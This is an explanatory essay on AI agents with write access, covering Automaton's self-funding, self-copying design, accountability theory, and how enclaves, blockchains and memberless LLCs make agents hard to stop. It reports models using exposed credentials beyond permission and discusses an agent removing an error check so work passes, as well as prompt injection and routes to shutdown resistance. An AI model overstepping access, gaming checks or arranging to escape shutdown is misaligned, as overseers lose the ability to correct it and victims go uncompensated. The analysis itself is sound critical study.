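# Whether AI systems that are not accountable to humans can be safely given write access to the world

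## What it means to give an AI write access to the world

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software and uses the result to choose the next one. It has write access when it can change something outside itself, such as a file, a bank balance or another person's plans. The term comes from computing, where an administrator may let one user read a document and let another alter it. Most agents act for a principal, a person or organisation that can usually revoke their access. A few developers have set out to build agents that need no principal. One of them, Sigil Wen, announced a system in February 2026 that, in his words, gives AI write access to the world, and the question's present wording comes from the dispute that followed.

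### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces more text. It can draft a letter but can't send it. Developers let models act through scaffolding, which *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) describes as a program, usually a simple one, that feeds prompts into the model and converts its output into commands for other systems. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects from 2023, worked this way. They mostly got stuck, but they showed that going from generating text to taking actions was easier than many people had assumed.

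An AI agent turns text into action by calling tools, which are functions such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a file system. *AgentBound* (2025) describes the sequence. The model generates a structured instruction that names the tool and fills in the details (for an email, the address, subject and text). Ordinary software then interprets and executes the instruction, and the result goes back into the model's context, the text from which it generates its next step. The model's requests reach the mail server only through other software, which can refuse them.

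Whether an AI system has write access depends largely on credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that make a computer system accept an action as authorised. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool together with a Google login, or a tool for running code together with an access token. All three options give access to the same files, but the browser and code tools also give access to much more.

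With early agents, one failed tool call could derail a whole task. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move since then to persistent workspaces, in which files, terminals, browsers, logs and permissions stay in place while the agent works, so that it can check its progress and recover from errors. This makes agents far more useful, but it also means that a bad output, once only text on a screen, may now be a command that has already run.

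### Reading, advising and writing

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, studied how much of what agents do is writing, using 177,436 public tools that developers released between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools write, which includes editing files, sending emails and steering drones. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. These figures exclude tools that companies build for themselves, and they don't measure how often agents called a tool after it was downloaded.

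Write access is the ability to change the state of something outside the AI system, rather than only read it or give advice. Toner and colleagues make the same distinction between a chatbot that suggests hacking tactics, whose effect on the world depends entirely on what its user does with them, and an agent that carries out the intrusion. Some cases are hard to classify this way, though.

Suppose a purchasing manager spends a year approving every order that an AI system drafts, each within seconds. The manager adds only a short delay, but the system can still only advise, because no order goes out without approval. It seems best to keep calling this advice, since the manager could start refusing orders tomorrow without anyone changing the system's access. But the approval step protects against bad orders only if the manager refuses them, and a manager who has stopped reading the orders cannot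 tell which ones to refuse.

A web search seems only to read, but it sends the query to someone else's server and leaves an entry in a log. The Model Context Protocol has one label for whether a tool modifies its environment and another for whether it reaches an "open world" of outside entities, for which its documentation gives web search as an example. A tool can therefore count as read-only and still send information out. On the protocol's blog (2026), its maintainers connect this to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: an agent has access to private data, reads text from an untrusted source and can communicate with the outside. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or a calendar event can then lead the model to send the private data away. An ordinary log entry is too small a change to count as writing, but a query that delivers a customer's records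 to an attacker does count, even though the agent used the same tool for both.

Many web pages accept contributions from anyone, so an agent that can browse the web can often post to it too. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had turned such a site into their message board.

Persuasion is harder to classify. If an agent emails a supplier and the supplier cancels a delivery, a human made the final decision, just as the purchasing manager did. But judging the system's advice is part of the manager's job. The supplier never took on that job and may not know that an AI system wrote the message. Sending the email therefore counts as writing to the world, and the cancelled delivery is part of its effect. A chatbot that talks its own user into something has no write access under this definition, but it can still cause harm.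 Stein notes that agents with only reasoning tools can deceive their users.

### What an agent can write to

Write access comes in four kinds, according to what the agent changes.

- **Digital records** are the largest group by far: files, program code, databases, websites, the permissions in an office's shared workspace. In Stein's data software tools make up 67% of everything published and 90% of downloads.
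- **Money** is a smaller category, but a fast-growing one. Developers have published tools for sending cryptocurrency and for placing financial trades.
- **People** come within reach through email, telephone calls and hiring.
- **Machines** include drones and anything else with a motor and a network connection.

The kinds of access overlap. Toner and colleagues point out that an agent managing a shop's stock might have only internet access and could still hire workers through an online platform or order goods to an address, so an agent can move physical things without a robot body. A limit on one kind of access may therefore not hold if another kind is open, since an agent can use money to hire people or a well-placed email to obtain a password. The protocol's maintainers similarly say that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on what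 else the agent can use in the same session.

How access is granted and how long it lasts also matter. A person can approve a single act or give standing permission for every act of some type. The protocol's labels mostly help applications decide which acts need approval. An application may let a read-only tool run without asking, but pause before running a destructive one to show the user, for example, which files the agent is about to delete. The labels are only hints and enforce nothing, so a supplier can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Users can also turn off approval requests altogether. Stein observes that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, has a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

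AI systems can also gain access that nobody decided to give them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI admitted research models had found publicly exposed credentials during a cybersecurity evaluation and used them on four accounts at four different services. Two of the accounts were read-only. OpenAI has also described a model under test that reused an access token another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Such credentials prove only possession, not the rightful owner's consent, so one that an agent takes without permission can work just as well as one it was given.

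Skill is also separate from access. At the May 2024 workshop on which Toner and colleagues based their report, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C. The agent had all the access it needed but reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have become much more capable since then. Wen's argument starts from the opposite case, a system with plenty of skill and no access.

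### Wen's argument and the design of Automaton

On 17 February 2026, Wen announced on X that he had built an AI that could pay its own way, improve itself and make copies of itself with no human involved, and he called it the first of its kind. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reproduces the post, which also refers to "the technology that finally gives AI write access to the world". In the accompanying manifesto, quoted in Cryptorank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, Wen predicts that AI agents will outnumber human internet users by orders of magnitude, with some acting for people and others entirely for themselves.

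Wen argues that permission has replaced intelligence as the bottleneck. He defended this thesis two days after the announcement in an interview that TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes. Models already write software good enough for leading programmers to use. Yet to rent a server, buy a domain name or put a program online, a model still needs a human to sign in, hand over a key or approve a payment. Wen regards login screens and payment forms as leftovers from a web that people built for people. A model would need neither if it had its own money and could pay machines directly. He also argues that it is safer to build such agents in the open, where anyone can watch how they develop, than to let them emerge in private.

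Conway Research's *Automaton*, part of the wider project Wen calls Conway, is his attempt to remove that human layer. The README in a public copy defines the system as an agent "with write access to the real world. No human operator required."

A human starts the agent by downloading and running the program. A setup routine asks for a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the instruction that sets the agent's purpose. The program then generates a wallet on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A wallet is a set of keys, and whoever has them can spend the cryptocurrency they control. The agent also uses these keys to sign in to Conway's servers, where a person would use an email address and a password.

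From then on the agent runs in a loop. At every turn the software gives the model the agent's identity, balance and history so far, and the model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result. The tools let it use a Linux computer with a command line, store files, register domains, make blockchain transactions and buy more model use. Between turns, a scheduled process called the "heartbeat" checks the agent's health and credit. The agent can act on records and money from the start, and on people once it has put a website online.

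The balance decides how well the agent runs:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent has all its functions and runs on a leading model |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | It keeps model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the program stops |

The agent can edit its own source code, install tools and change its schedule while it runs. The software logs each change, limits the rate of changes and keeps certain files off limits. An agent that does well can also make copies of itself by renting a new machine, putting money in the copy's wallet, writing the copy's first instruction and letting it run. Parent and copy can exchange messages, but each has its own funds.

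Every copy of the agent inherits three fixed laws, in order of priority. First, it must not harm humans physically, financially or psychologically, and when in doubt it must not act, even if it will not survive as a result. Second, it must earn its living by honest work that others pay for voluntarily. Third, it must never deceive anyone about what it is, but it need not obey strangers. The creator has full rights to audit every change.

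These are real attempts at restraint, and critics who call Automaton lawless have not read its documentation, but it is less clear how much the laws restrain it. Locking the file protects the laws' wording but doesn't make the model follow them. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which something outside the model enforces, and the three laws look like hints as the README describes them. The design also has some tension, because an agent at the critical level is supposed to seek "any path to revenue" just when honest work has failed to cover its bills. Wen released the code under a licence that allows anyone to modify it, so a person who dislikes the laws can delete them before starting a copy.

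The audit rights only let the creator observe the agent. The README lists three creator commands, which show the agent's status, display its logs and send it money, but none of them stops it. A creator who runs the program on a home computer can end the process or unplug the machine, but that power comes from owning the computer.

### How much of the claim holds

The claim that Automaton was first is doubtful. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, already ran agents that had their own wallets and social-media accounts, issued digital tokens to fund themselves, and bred successors. Christopher acknowledges that wallets, machine payments and the heartbeat all existed before Automaton, but says the rule that an agent must earn enough or stop is new. That rule also has a precedent in Spore.fun, where researchers watched agents survive or go extinct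 under market pressure.

"No human operator" needs a more careful definition, because whether an agent has an operator determines whether anybody can intervene. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale for judging this. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that acquires and spends its own resources and keeps running without continuing human participation, and it describes four levels leading up to that point.

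| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools, while a sponsor supplies accounts, computing and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Holds funds and earns at least what it spends | Shutting down its host, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Starts copies on new machines and hands over keys and memory | Taking copies down faster than new ones start |
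| 4 | Also revises its own code and strategy as conditions change | More than any single party can easily manage |

Automaton has code for all four levels, but in February 2026 its population of agents as a whole was at level 1 because it depended on a sponsor, even if a few individual agents were paying their way. In the interview, Wen described loading server credits $1,000 at a time, seeing the agents use them up within minutes, and running his personal credit cards to their limit. The agents also ran on Conway's own servers and largely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, any of which could refuse service. One of the models on offer, Kimi K2.5, has weights that anyone can download and run elsewhere, so no supplier could cut off access to it in the same way.

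*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a general version of this objection. A wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a human approving each step. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent, nor does it make the agent harder to shut down, because whoever operates the servers can still switch them off. The survey adds that agents already use conventional financial services through software, without cryptocurrency.

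Wen is right that capable models often wait on a human signature. But Stein's figures show that people have been granting write access quickly through ordinary tools they install and accounts they own, where somebody can still revoke it. The login screen that Wen wants to remove slows an agent down, but it also gives a person the chance to refuse. To make his case for autonomy, he would have to show what replaces that chance. His answer is openness, which lets outsiders see what the agents do but doesn't give them the means to stop one.

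### Safe for whom, and unaccountable in what sense

Whether an unaccountable AI system can safely have write access depends on who has to be safe and by what standard. An Automaton that wastes its balance on idle servers costs only its creator money. If the same program sends out fraudulent offers, the losses fall on strangers who never agreed to the experiment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had humanity as a whole in mind when he warned Wen of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". Automaton's first law requires that it do no harm at all, a stricter standard than anyone applies to a human employee with a company credit card. Other possible standards are that the agent does no more harm than a person with the same access would, or only that none of its harm is beyond repair. An agent that errs less often than people do might meet the first of these two standards and fail the second,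 if one of its rare errors is permanent.

The second question is what "unaccountable" means. Accountability is, roughly, an obligation to explain one's conduct to somebody who can judge it, impose consequences and correct it. An agent can meet some parts of this definition and not others. Automaton's creator can read its logs but may be unable to halt a copy that the agent has paid to run on someone else's servers, though the owner of those servers can. Someone the copy has cheated may find a wallet address on a public ledger but no name.

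## When an AI answers to no one

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability more exactly. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Under his narrower definition, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

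Under this definition, an actor who is free to say nothing is not accountable. Nor is an actor who only issues statements to the general public, because no particular forum can question the actor about them. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can report to a parliament that does. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

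Bovens was writing about officials and public bodies, so applying his definition to an AI agent requires deciding who the actor is. The agent can write an explanation on request, but it has no salary, liberty or reputation to lose. In practice a person or company answers in its place, much as a minister answers to parliament for officials' mistakes and then addresses them within the ministry. An agent is therefore accountable if some person or organisation has to answer for its conduct and can correct it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies Bovens's definition to AI agents and lists correction among the things a forum can demand. Correction is especially important for software because an uncorrected agent may repeat the same error every time it runs.

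### What accountability is not

An AI agent can be transparent without being accountable, though people often confuse the two. If a trading agent has no owner, every payment it makes may appear on a blockchain, but nobody has to answer questions about those payments. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, because those who hold an actor to account need information. Shi and DiFranzo likewise regard a log as evidence for an inquiry, not the inquiry itself. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for safeguards that a reader could find. In 37, they clearly found ways of monitoring or recording what an agent did. Only six documents made clear where someone could step in before an action took effect, two made clear how to recover from a wrong action, and one made clear how an affected person could challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo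 chose documents rich in technical detail, and developers may have safeguards that they don't publish. Even so, the wide gap between monitoring and the other safeguards supports their worry that people will accept a good record of an agent's actions in place of someone who answers for them.

Legal liability means the law makes someone pay for harm. An insurer might settle every claim against a delivery company's agent without anyone asking why the agent did what it did. Conversely, a civil servant may have to explain a foolish but lawful decision to a committee without owing anyone compensation.

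Control is the power to direct or stop what a person or an AI does. Bovens regards accountability as one form of control, which works after the fact by making people justify what they did. Orders, budgets and laws can steer conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain it. An anonymous fraudster who can switch off an AI agent at any moment has full control of it, yet nobody can hold the fraudster accountable.

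Having good values is also different from being accountable. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call them to account. Automaton's three laws, which require honesty and harmlessness, aim at the virtue. An agent might follow them perfectly for years without anyone being answerable for what it does. An office agent that often cuts corners can still be fully accountable if its operator has to explain and correct each lapse.

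### Three ways of being unaccountable

Sometimes nobody is in charge of an AI agent, because its owner has died or abandoned it, or because it is a copy that another agent made of itself and no human took responsibility for it. A court could appoint someone to take over if that person could get the keys that control the agent.

In other cases somebody is responsible but cannot intervene. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, call this the incapacitation gap. Their example is Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that pools and redistributes cryptocurrency to hide the link between sender and recipient. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The service kept running because it consists of smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that usually nobody can alter after release. Pertsev was accountable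 in every sense Bovens lists, but the court could not correct the software through him.

Finally, an agent may have an owner whom nobody can identify, as when the only clue is a wallet address. Hu and Rong group this case with the ownerless agent as an "accountability gap", since in both a regulator has nobody to address. It seems better to separate them, because a hidden owner can still stop the agent and may one day make a mistake that lets investigators identify them.

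### How infrastructure becomes hard to override

Whether anyone can intervene depends largely on the machines and networks that the agent runs on. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly these resist one party's attempt to change or stop what runs on them. An agent on an ordinary cloud server, however intelligent, is at the soft end because the provider can switch it off. At the hard end, no single party can do so, including the original developers. Hardness does not depend on the agent's intelligence, so even a simple program with fixed rules is hard if nobody can alter the rules or halt the program.

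A secure enclave adds hardness by shutting out the owner of the machine. It is a sealed part of a processor whose memory the operating system, the administrator and the cloud company can neither read nor change. If an agent keeps its wallet keys there, nobody outside can copy them to spend its money or sign in its name. The enclave can also produce a cryptographic proof, called a remote attestation, that the program inside matches a published fingerprint. Strangers then don't have to trust the computer's owner to check that nobody has tampered with the agent.

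The computer's owner can still shut it down. An agent can survive this only if it can restart elsewhere, so some developers use networks of independently owned computers, where software assigns the work and pays the owners in digital tokens. These owners cannot see what an enclave on their machines is computing.

A blockchain protects the agent's money and rules. Thousands of computers around the world check every transaction against the same rules and agree on a single record. When an agent signs a valid payment, the network carries it out even if the owner of one computer refuses to process it. Smart contracts are also hard to block, because they run as written unless the developer built in a way to change them. To override one from outside, a large majority of those who run the network would have to agree. Large language models are much too big to run on a blockchain, so developers who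 want both kinds of protection run the agent in an enclave and keep its money on a chain.

They have reasons for this besides escaping the law. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed people who build and study such agents and found that privacy, resistance to censorship and shared ownership all attracted them. Supporters also trust an agent more if no human behind it can manipulate it. A fund manager that nobody can bribe is appealing, but the enclave that protects it from thieves also prevents a court from intervening, and the model inside can still make mistakes or be tricked.

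People can sometimes control part of what an AI agent does but not the rest. X could have suspended the account of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that raised money through its social-media following, but had no power over its cryptocurrency. Freysa, another experiment, guarded a pot of prize money, and people could change its decisions about that money only by persuading it.

Hu and Rong are right that an agent's independence is a matter of degree, but hardness measures only how difficult an agent is to stop, not whether anybody has to explain its conduct. The anonymous fraudster's agent is very soft if it runs on a rented server that the provider could switch off today, but its victims still have nobody to question.

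### Three agents put to the test

An office coding agent is the easiest case and probably the most common. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to tidy up some code, and it deletes a table that another team relied on. The programmer has to explain this to a manager, who can issue a reprimand, and an administrator can revoke the agent's credentials within minutes. All of Bovens's conditions hold, although the programmer may not know why the agent deleted the table. If the programmer asks the agent, the answer comes from the system whose conduct is in question. The other team may have less recourse. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record while the people affected receive no notice and have no way to get the action corrected.

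An agent whose owner has died may or may not come under someone else's control. If it ran a small online shop from her cloud account, her executor may be able to take over the account and become its new principal. If there is no executor, her bank card eventually expires and the cloud company shuts down the server. Until then, the company can stop the agent at any time, but it does not have to explain what the shop has been selling. If the agent instead pays its bills from a wallet whose keys exist only in a secure enclave, the executor cannot inherit the keys, and the shop can stay open for as long as it makes money. In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) suggests that some people might choose such an arrangement and leave their wealth to software because charities often fail to carry out donors' instructions.

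In February 2026, Automaton still relied on outside suppliers. Hu and colleagues note that the supplier of a rented model can halt an agent instantly by banning its account or withdrawing the model. But no supplier has to explain what an Automaton did, and anyone it cheated would have to persuade a supplier to act. The creator might have to answer in court but, without a stop command, may be unable to correct the agent. If the agent moved to a downloadable model on a stranger's machine, its old suppliers would lose their power over it without anyone else becoming more responsible for it.

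### A company with no human members

A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but people normally make its decisions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already lets software make those decisions on its own. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps.

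1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any machines it needs to the company.
4. The founder resigns, and the company has no members left.

Bayern regards the first three steps as largely uncontroversial, but the fourth is contested. A model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Such a gap can arise innocently, for instance when the last parent in a family company dies before the children take over. The statute lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot override, and Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule is not among them. He concluded that a founder could opt out of it. His critic Matthew Scherer replied that courts would not let a company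 continue indefinitely without members, whatever the statute's literal wording.

To get round this, Bayern proposes that the founder set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then resign from both. Each company would then have a member, with no human belonging to either. LoPucki questions the reading of the law that lets an LLC exist without members, but accepts that the pair would work.

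LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, is alarmed by what he calls algorithmic entities, companies that software controls without human participation. He expects them to prosper most in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human rivals because they are "harder to catch and impossible to punish". Registering as a company would give the software a respectable identity under which it could trade, hire people and build up wealth, while its customers and the police assumed that humans were running it.

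LoPucki also doubts that governments could prevent this. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere, under the company law of the place it chose. States and small countries compete to sell registrations by regulating less. Registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. When he wrote, most American states sold them without finding out who owned or controlled the company. If one state banned algorithmic entities, they would probably register elsewhere.

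The warning about crime seems overstated, because a criminal's software can take payments through a wallet without registering anything. Registration gives a court an address, assets to seize and a company to dissolve. Bayern adds that an LLC does not protect designers from liability for their own negligence, so a selfish developer has little reason to set one up. A company like this could even be partly accountable by Bovens's test, since it could hire a lawyer to explain its conduct to a court and lose its money if the explanation failed. LoPucki is more convincing about disguise, because people the company has harmed might spend years looking for human owners who do not exist.

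It is still unclear whether the law allows any of this. Bayern and Scherer were both predicting how courts would read the statutes in force in 2019. Some places have since passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote through software on a blockchain, but an undated web page, the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, reports that these laws are still written for human voters. The two-company version probably satisfies the wording of some ordinary LLC statutes, even though no legislature intended it. One permissive state might be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it is registered. For that reason Bayern (2019), writing on the University of Oxford's law blog, thought only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous companies.

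### Why penalties steer people but not software

A court could fine a memberless company, but the prospect of a fine might have no effect on the software that runs it. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes this argument about AI agents in general, starting from how institutions trust people. A laboratory that gives a scientist access to its supercomputer relies partly on the scientist's good character. It also relies on the scientist knowing that misuse could end their career and taking that into account when deciding what to do.

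An AI agent has no career to protect. After an incident, engineers may retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben regards these as repairs to a component. The agent selects the action, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

An agent asked to fix a failed physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening the tolerance for numerical error or by removing the check that revealed the fault. A scientist tempted to do the same knows they may face consequences later. The agent has nothing at stake, though it may still avoid the shortcut because of its training or because a monitor blocks the change.

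Training also penalises bad behaviour, but it differs from punishment because it shapes the model's tendencies in advance and doesn't give the finished model anything to lose when it acts. Foresight doesn't make up for having nothing to lose, since an agent may correctly predict that a shortcut will conceal an error and still take it if the people who set its task reward only a finished run.

DeBardeleben accepts that a future system might care about its own survival or reputation, so that penalties could deter it. Such a system would also have a reason to resist shutdown and hide its faults. Automaton's rule that an agent must earn enough to cover its running costs or stop running is a crude form of deterrence. The agent stops when its wallet is empty, however anyone judges its conduct, so profitable fraud would keep it running as well as honest work would.

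People fear consequences and AI agents don't, but this difference doesn't show that agents behave worse. DeBardeleben grants that such fear is often a weak influence on humans and that many AI systems will outperform many humans. An agent that reliably refuses to take shortcuts may be safer than an employee who is afraid of being punished. But when the agent's training fails, fear won't hold it back, so another check needs to be in place already.

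### Is it enough that a maker or operator answers?

The makers and operators of autopilots and hospital scanners answer for the harm these machines cause, and the prospect of paying for an accident gives them a reason to be careful. Penalties cannot deter software, but on this view they only need to deter the firm behind it.

DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that a firm's liability affects an agent's conduct only if it leads the firm to restrict the agent before it acts, such as by granting narrow permissions and requiring independent review of risky changes. Otherwise, liability mostly determines who pays afterwards. If firms set such restrictions, the answer seems good enough for the office coding agent and for other agents that an identifiable company runs and can switch off.

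Hu and Rong reply that some systems have no such company behind them. They divide an AI system into six layers and describe how the party a regulator would normally approach can disappear from each.

| Layer | Who normally answers | How that party can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that offers it as a service | The company publishes the model, and strangers alter and share copies |
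| Training | One of a few firms with large computing clusters | Many participants train a model together over the internet |
| Computing | A cloud provider | The agent runs on a home computer or in an enclave on a stranger's machine |
| Harness (the prompts, tools and permissions around the model) | The platform that wrote it | Anyone can copy and change an open-source version within hours |
| Identity | A named user or corporate customer | Outsiders see only a wallet address, or the agent has no principal |
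| Ownership | Whoever can change the agent or switch it off | The agent has its own keys, and nobody can alter the contracts it runs on |

Parts of this have already happened. The INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B projects trained sizeable models on computers whose owners did not need to know or trust one another. Hu and Rong consider the agents of Spore.fun the fullest example so far, because even the people who launched them cannot inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down.

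The firms and individuals who remain each have a reason not to answer for what the agent does. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong observe that a cable company carries traffic without examining it, the operators of a blockchain process any transaction that follows the rules, and the owner of a rented machine cannot see into the enclave. Bovens describes a similar "problem of many hands" in large bureaucracies, where so many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. Courts often deal with this by holding the whole organisation responsible, but a fully decentralised agent may have no organisation behind it.

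Even so, Hu and Rong go too far when they argue that partial decentralisation across the layers is enough to put a system beyond control. A running agent needs a model, a computer and a source of money at the same time, and in *Sovereign Agents* they acknowledge that failure at any layer can bring an agent down. If it depends on one commercial model, the supplier can stop it, however hard the other layers are to shut down. Hu and Rong answer that an agent under pressure can move to infrastructure that is harder to shut down, which is getting cheaper. That is a serious point, but a person or the agent itself has to make the move before the supplier acts. The training layer matters less here than the others, because once a model can be downloaded, finding the people who trained it does not help anyone stop a particular agent.

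Tornado Cash is an imperfect guide for a similar reason. Its contracts are fixed programs that nobody has to keep supplied, whereas an agent built on a large model has to keep buying computing. Sanctions left the contracts intact, but Hu and Rong report that the service's traffic fell sharply because intermediaries complied with the sanctions.

The reply therefore succeeds only against agents that have their own keys, pay their own bills and can replace any supplier that drops them, which is a narrower target than Hu and Rong intend. Punishing the person who launched such an agent may be just, and may discourage further launches, but it does not correct the agent already running. Only its computing suppliers could do that, and they may not know they are supplying it.

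## What changes when an AI can spend money

An agent that nobody can correct still needs money to pay for the computing that keeps it running. Money is also an unusually general form of write access, because an agent can use it to buy almost anything that somebody is willing to sell, whereas a database password only lets it change that database.

The most obvious thing for an AI agent to buy is more computing. Qu and colleagues list model suppliers and cloud services that accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can spend its balance directly on model use and server time. They also describe RentaHuman, a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde paid strangers $500 each to run errands, according to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* by the agent's owner, pashpashpash. One man sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an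 hour without his phone, and another climbed a snowy peak in Utah. The errands were harmless, but they show that an agent can pay for the cooperation of people who don't share its aims or know what their errand is for.

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that safety researchers should treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, their term for a skill that suggests a model could do great harm. They point out that tests of whether a model could copy itself already check whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Their position seems too strong for a wallet with $20 in it, since the danger grows with the balance and with the agent's skill at using what it buys.

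The ability to spend money, like other write access, doesn't depend on how skilled an AI is. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) counts an agent as a financial actor only if it can initiate or shape a transaction. This definition includes a simple script with authority over a wallet but excludes a sophisticated customer-service bot that can't make commitments on anyone's behalf.

### Paying under a person's mandate

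The simplest way to let an agent spend is to give it a card number. The bank then sees an ordinary purchase and has no way of knowing whether the cardholder wanted it. Google and a group of payment companies introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to supply that missing evidence. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the person has authorised. In outline, a purchase goes like this:

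1. The person tells the agent what to buy and within what limits, such as two concert tickets for under $200, and signs a mandate that records this.
2. The agent finds a seller, who puts together a basket at a fixed price and signs it.
3. If the person is present, they check the basket and sign it too. If they are away, the agent can go ahead on the strength of the first mandate.
4. The bank or card network receives a further mandate, which discloses that an agent took part. It approves or refuses the payment, and the seller delivers.

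If the tickets are for the wrong night, the signatures help show whether the person approved the wrong date, the agent exceeded its instructions or the seller sent something else. They are less informative when the mandate is vague. "Make me some money" rules out almost nothing an agent might do with a card, whereas "two tickets under $200" rules out nearly everything.

Most financial firms are moving slowly in this direction. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which 55% of firms' reported uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but only a small share were fully autonomous.

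### Paying from the agent's own wallet

The second route needs no cardholder and uses x402, an open standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The standard is named after 402, a long-standing but rarely used web server code for "Payment Required". Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, most often at one US dollar.

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast or an hour of computing.
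2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's software signs a payment with the wallet's key and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server, or an intermediary working for it, checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain. The server then delivers.

The whole payment can take seconds and cost a fraction of a cent, which suits an agent that buys thousands of small services. The seller never asks for the buyer's name or opens an account for them. Wen built Automaton around payments of this kind.

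| | Card payment under an AP2 mandate | x402 payment from the agent's own wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | A person, in a signed record | Whoever, or whatever, has the key |
| What the seller can check | That a customer approved the purchase | That the payment is valid |
| Who can refuse it | The person, the seller, the bank or card network | The seller, the intermediary or the stablecoin's issuer |
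| What happens after a mistake | The bank can often reverse the payment | The recipient has to agree to send the money back |

However, the technology doesn't determine who is in charge. AP2 also supports stablecoins, and a company can put $50 in a wallet for an agent it supervises closely and pay the agent's bills through x402.

It is also unclear how much agents need blockchain payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says these payments have low fees and don't assume that every account has a human owner, but criticizes their supporters for mostly showing that they work without measuring whether they work better than conventional payments. Gong expects agents to experiment first on blockchains anyway. A bank has to identify its customer and decide who is liable before it opens an account, whereas public blockchains already let software control an address.

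### Marino and Juels's case against giving agents cryptocurrency

Marino (University of Cambridge) and Juels (Cornell Tech) argue that cryptocurrency creates kinds of AI harm that ordinary money doesn't. They start with four properties of blockchains.

The first is called sovereignty. Ordinary money passes through banks, which can monitor a payment, halt it or freeze the account on a government's orders, whereas blockchains are designed to work without such an institution. The second is immutability, which means that once the network has accepted a transaction or a smart contract, nobody can normally reverse or delete it. The third is pseudonymity. Balances belong to addresses derived from cryptographic keys, with no name attached, so an observer may be unable to tell a human's transactions from an agent's. Finally, transactions are "trustless", because a smart contract pays automatically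 when its conditions are met, so a buyer and a seller who distrust each other can still do business.

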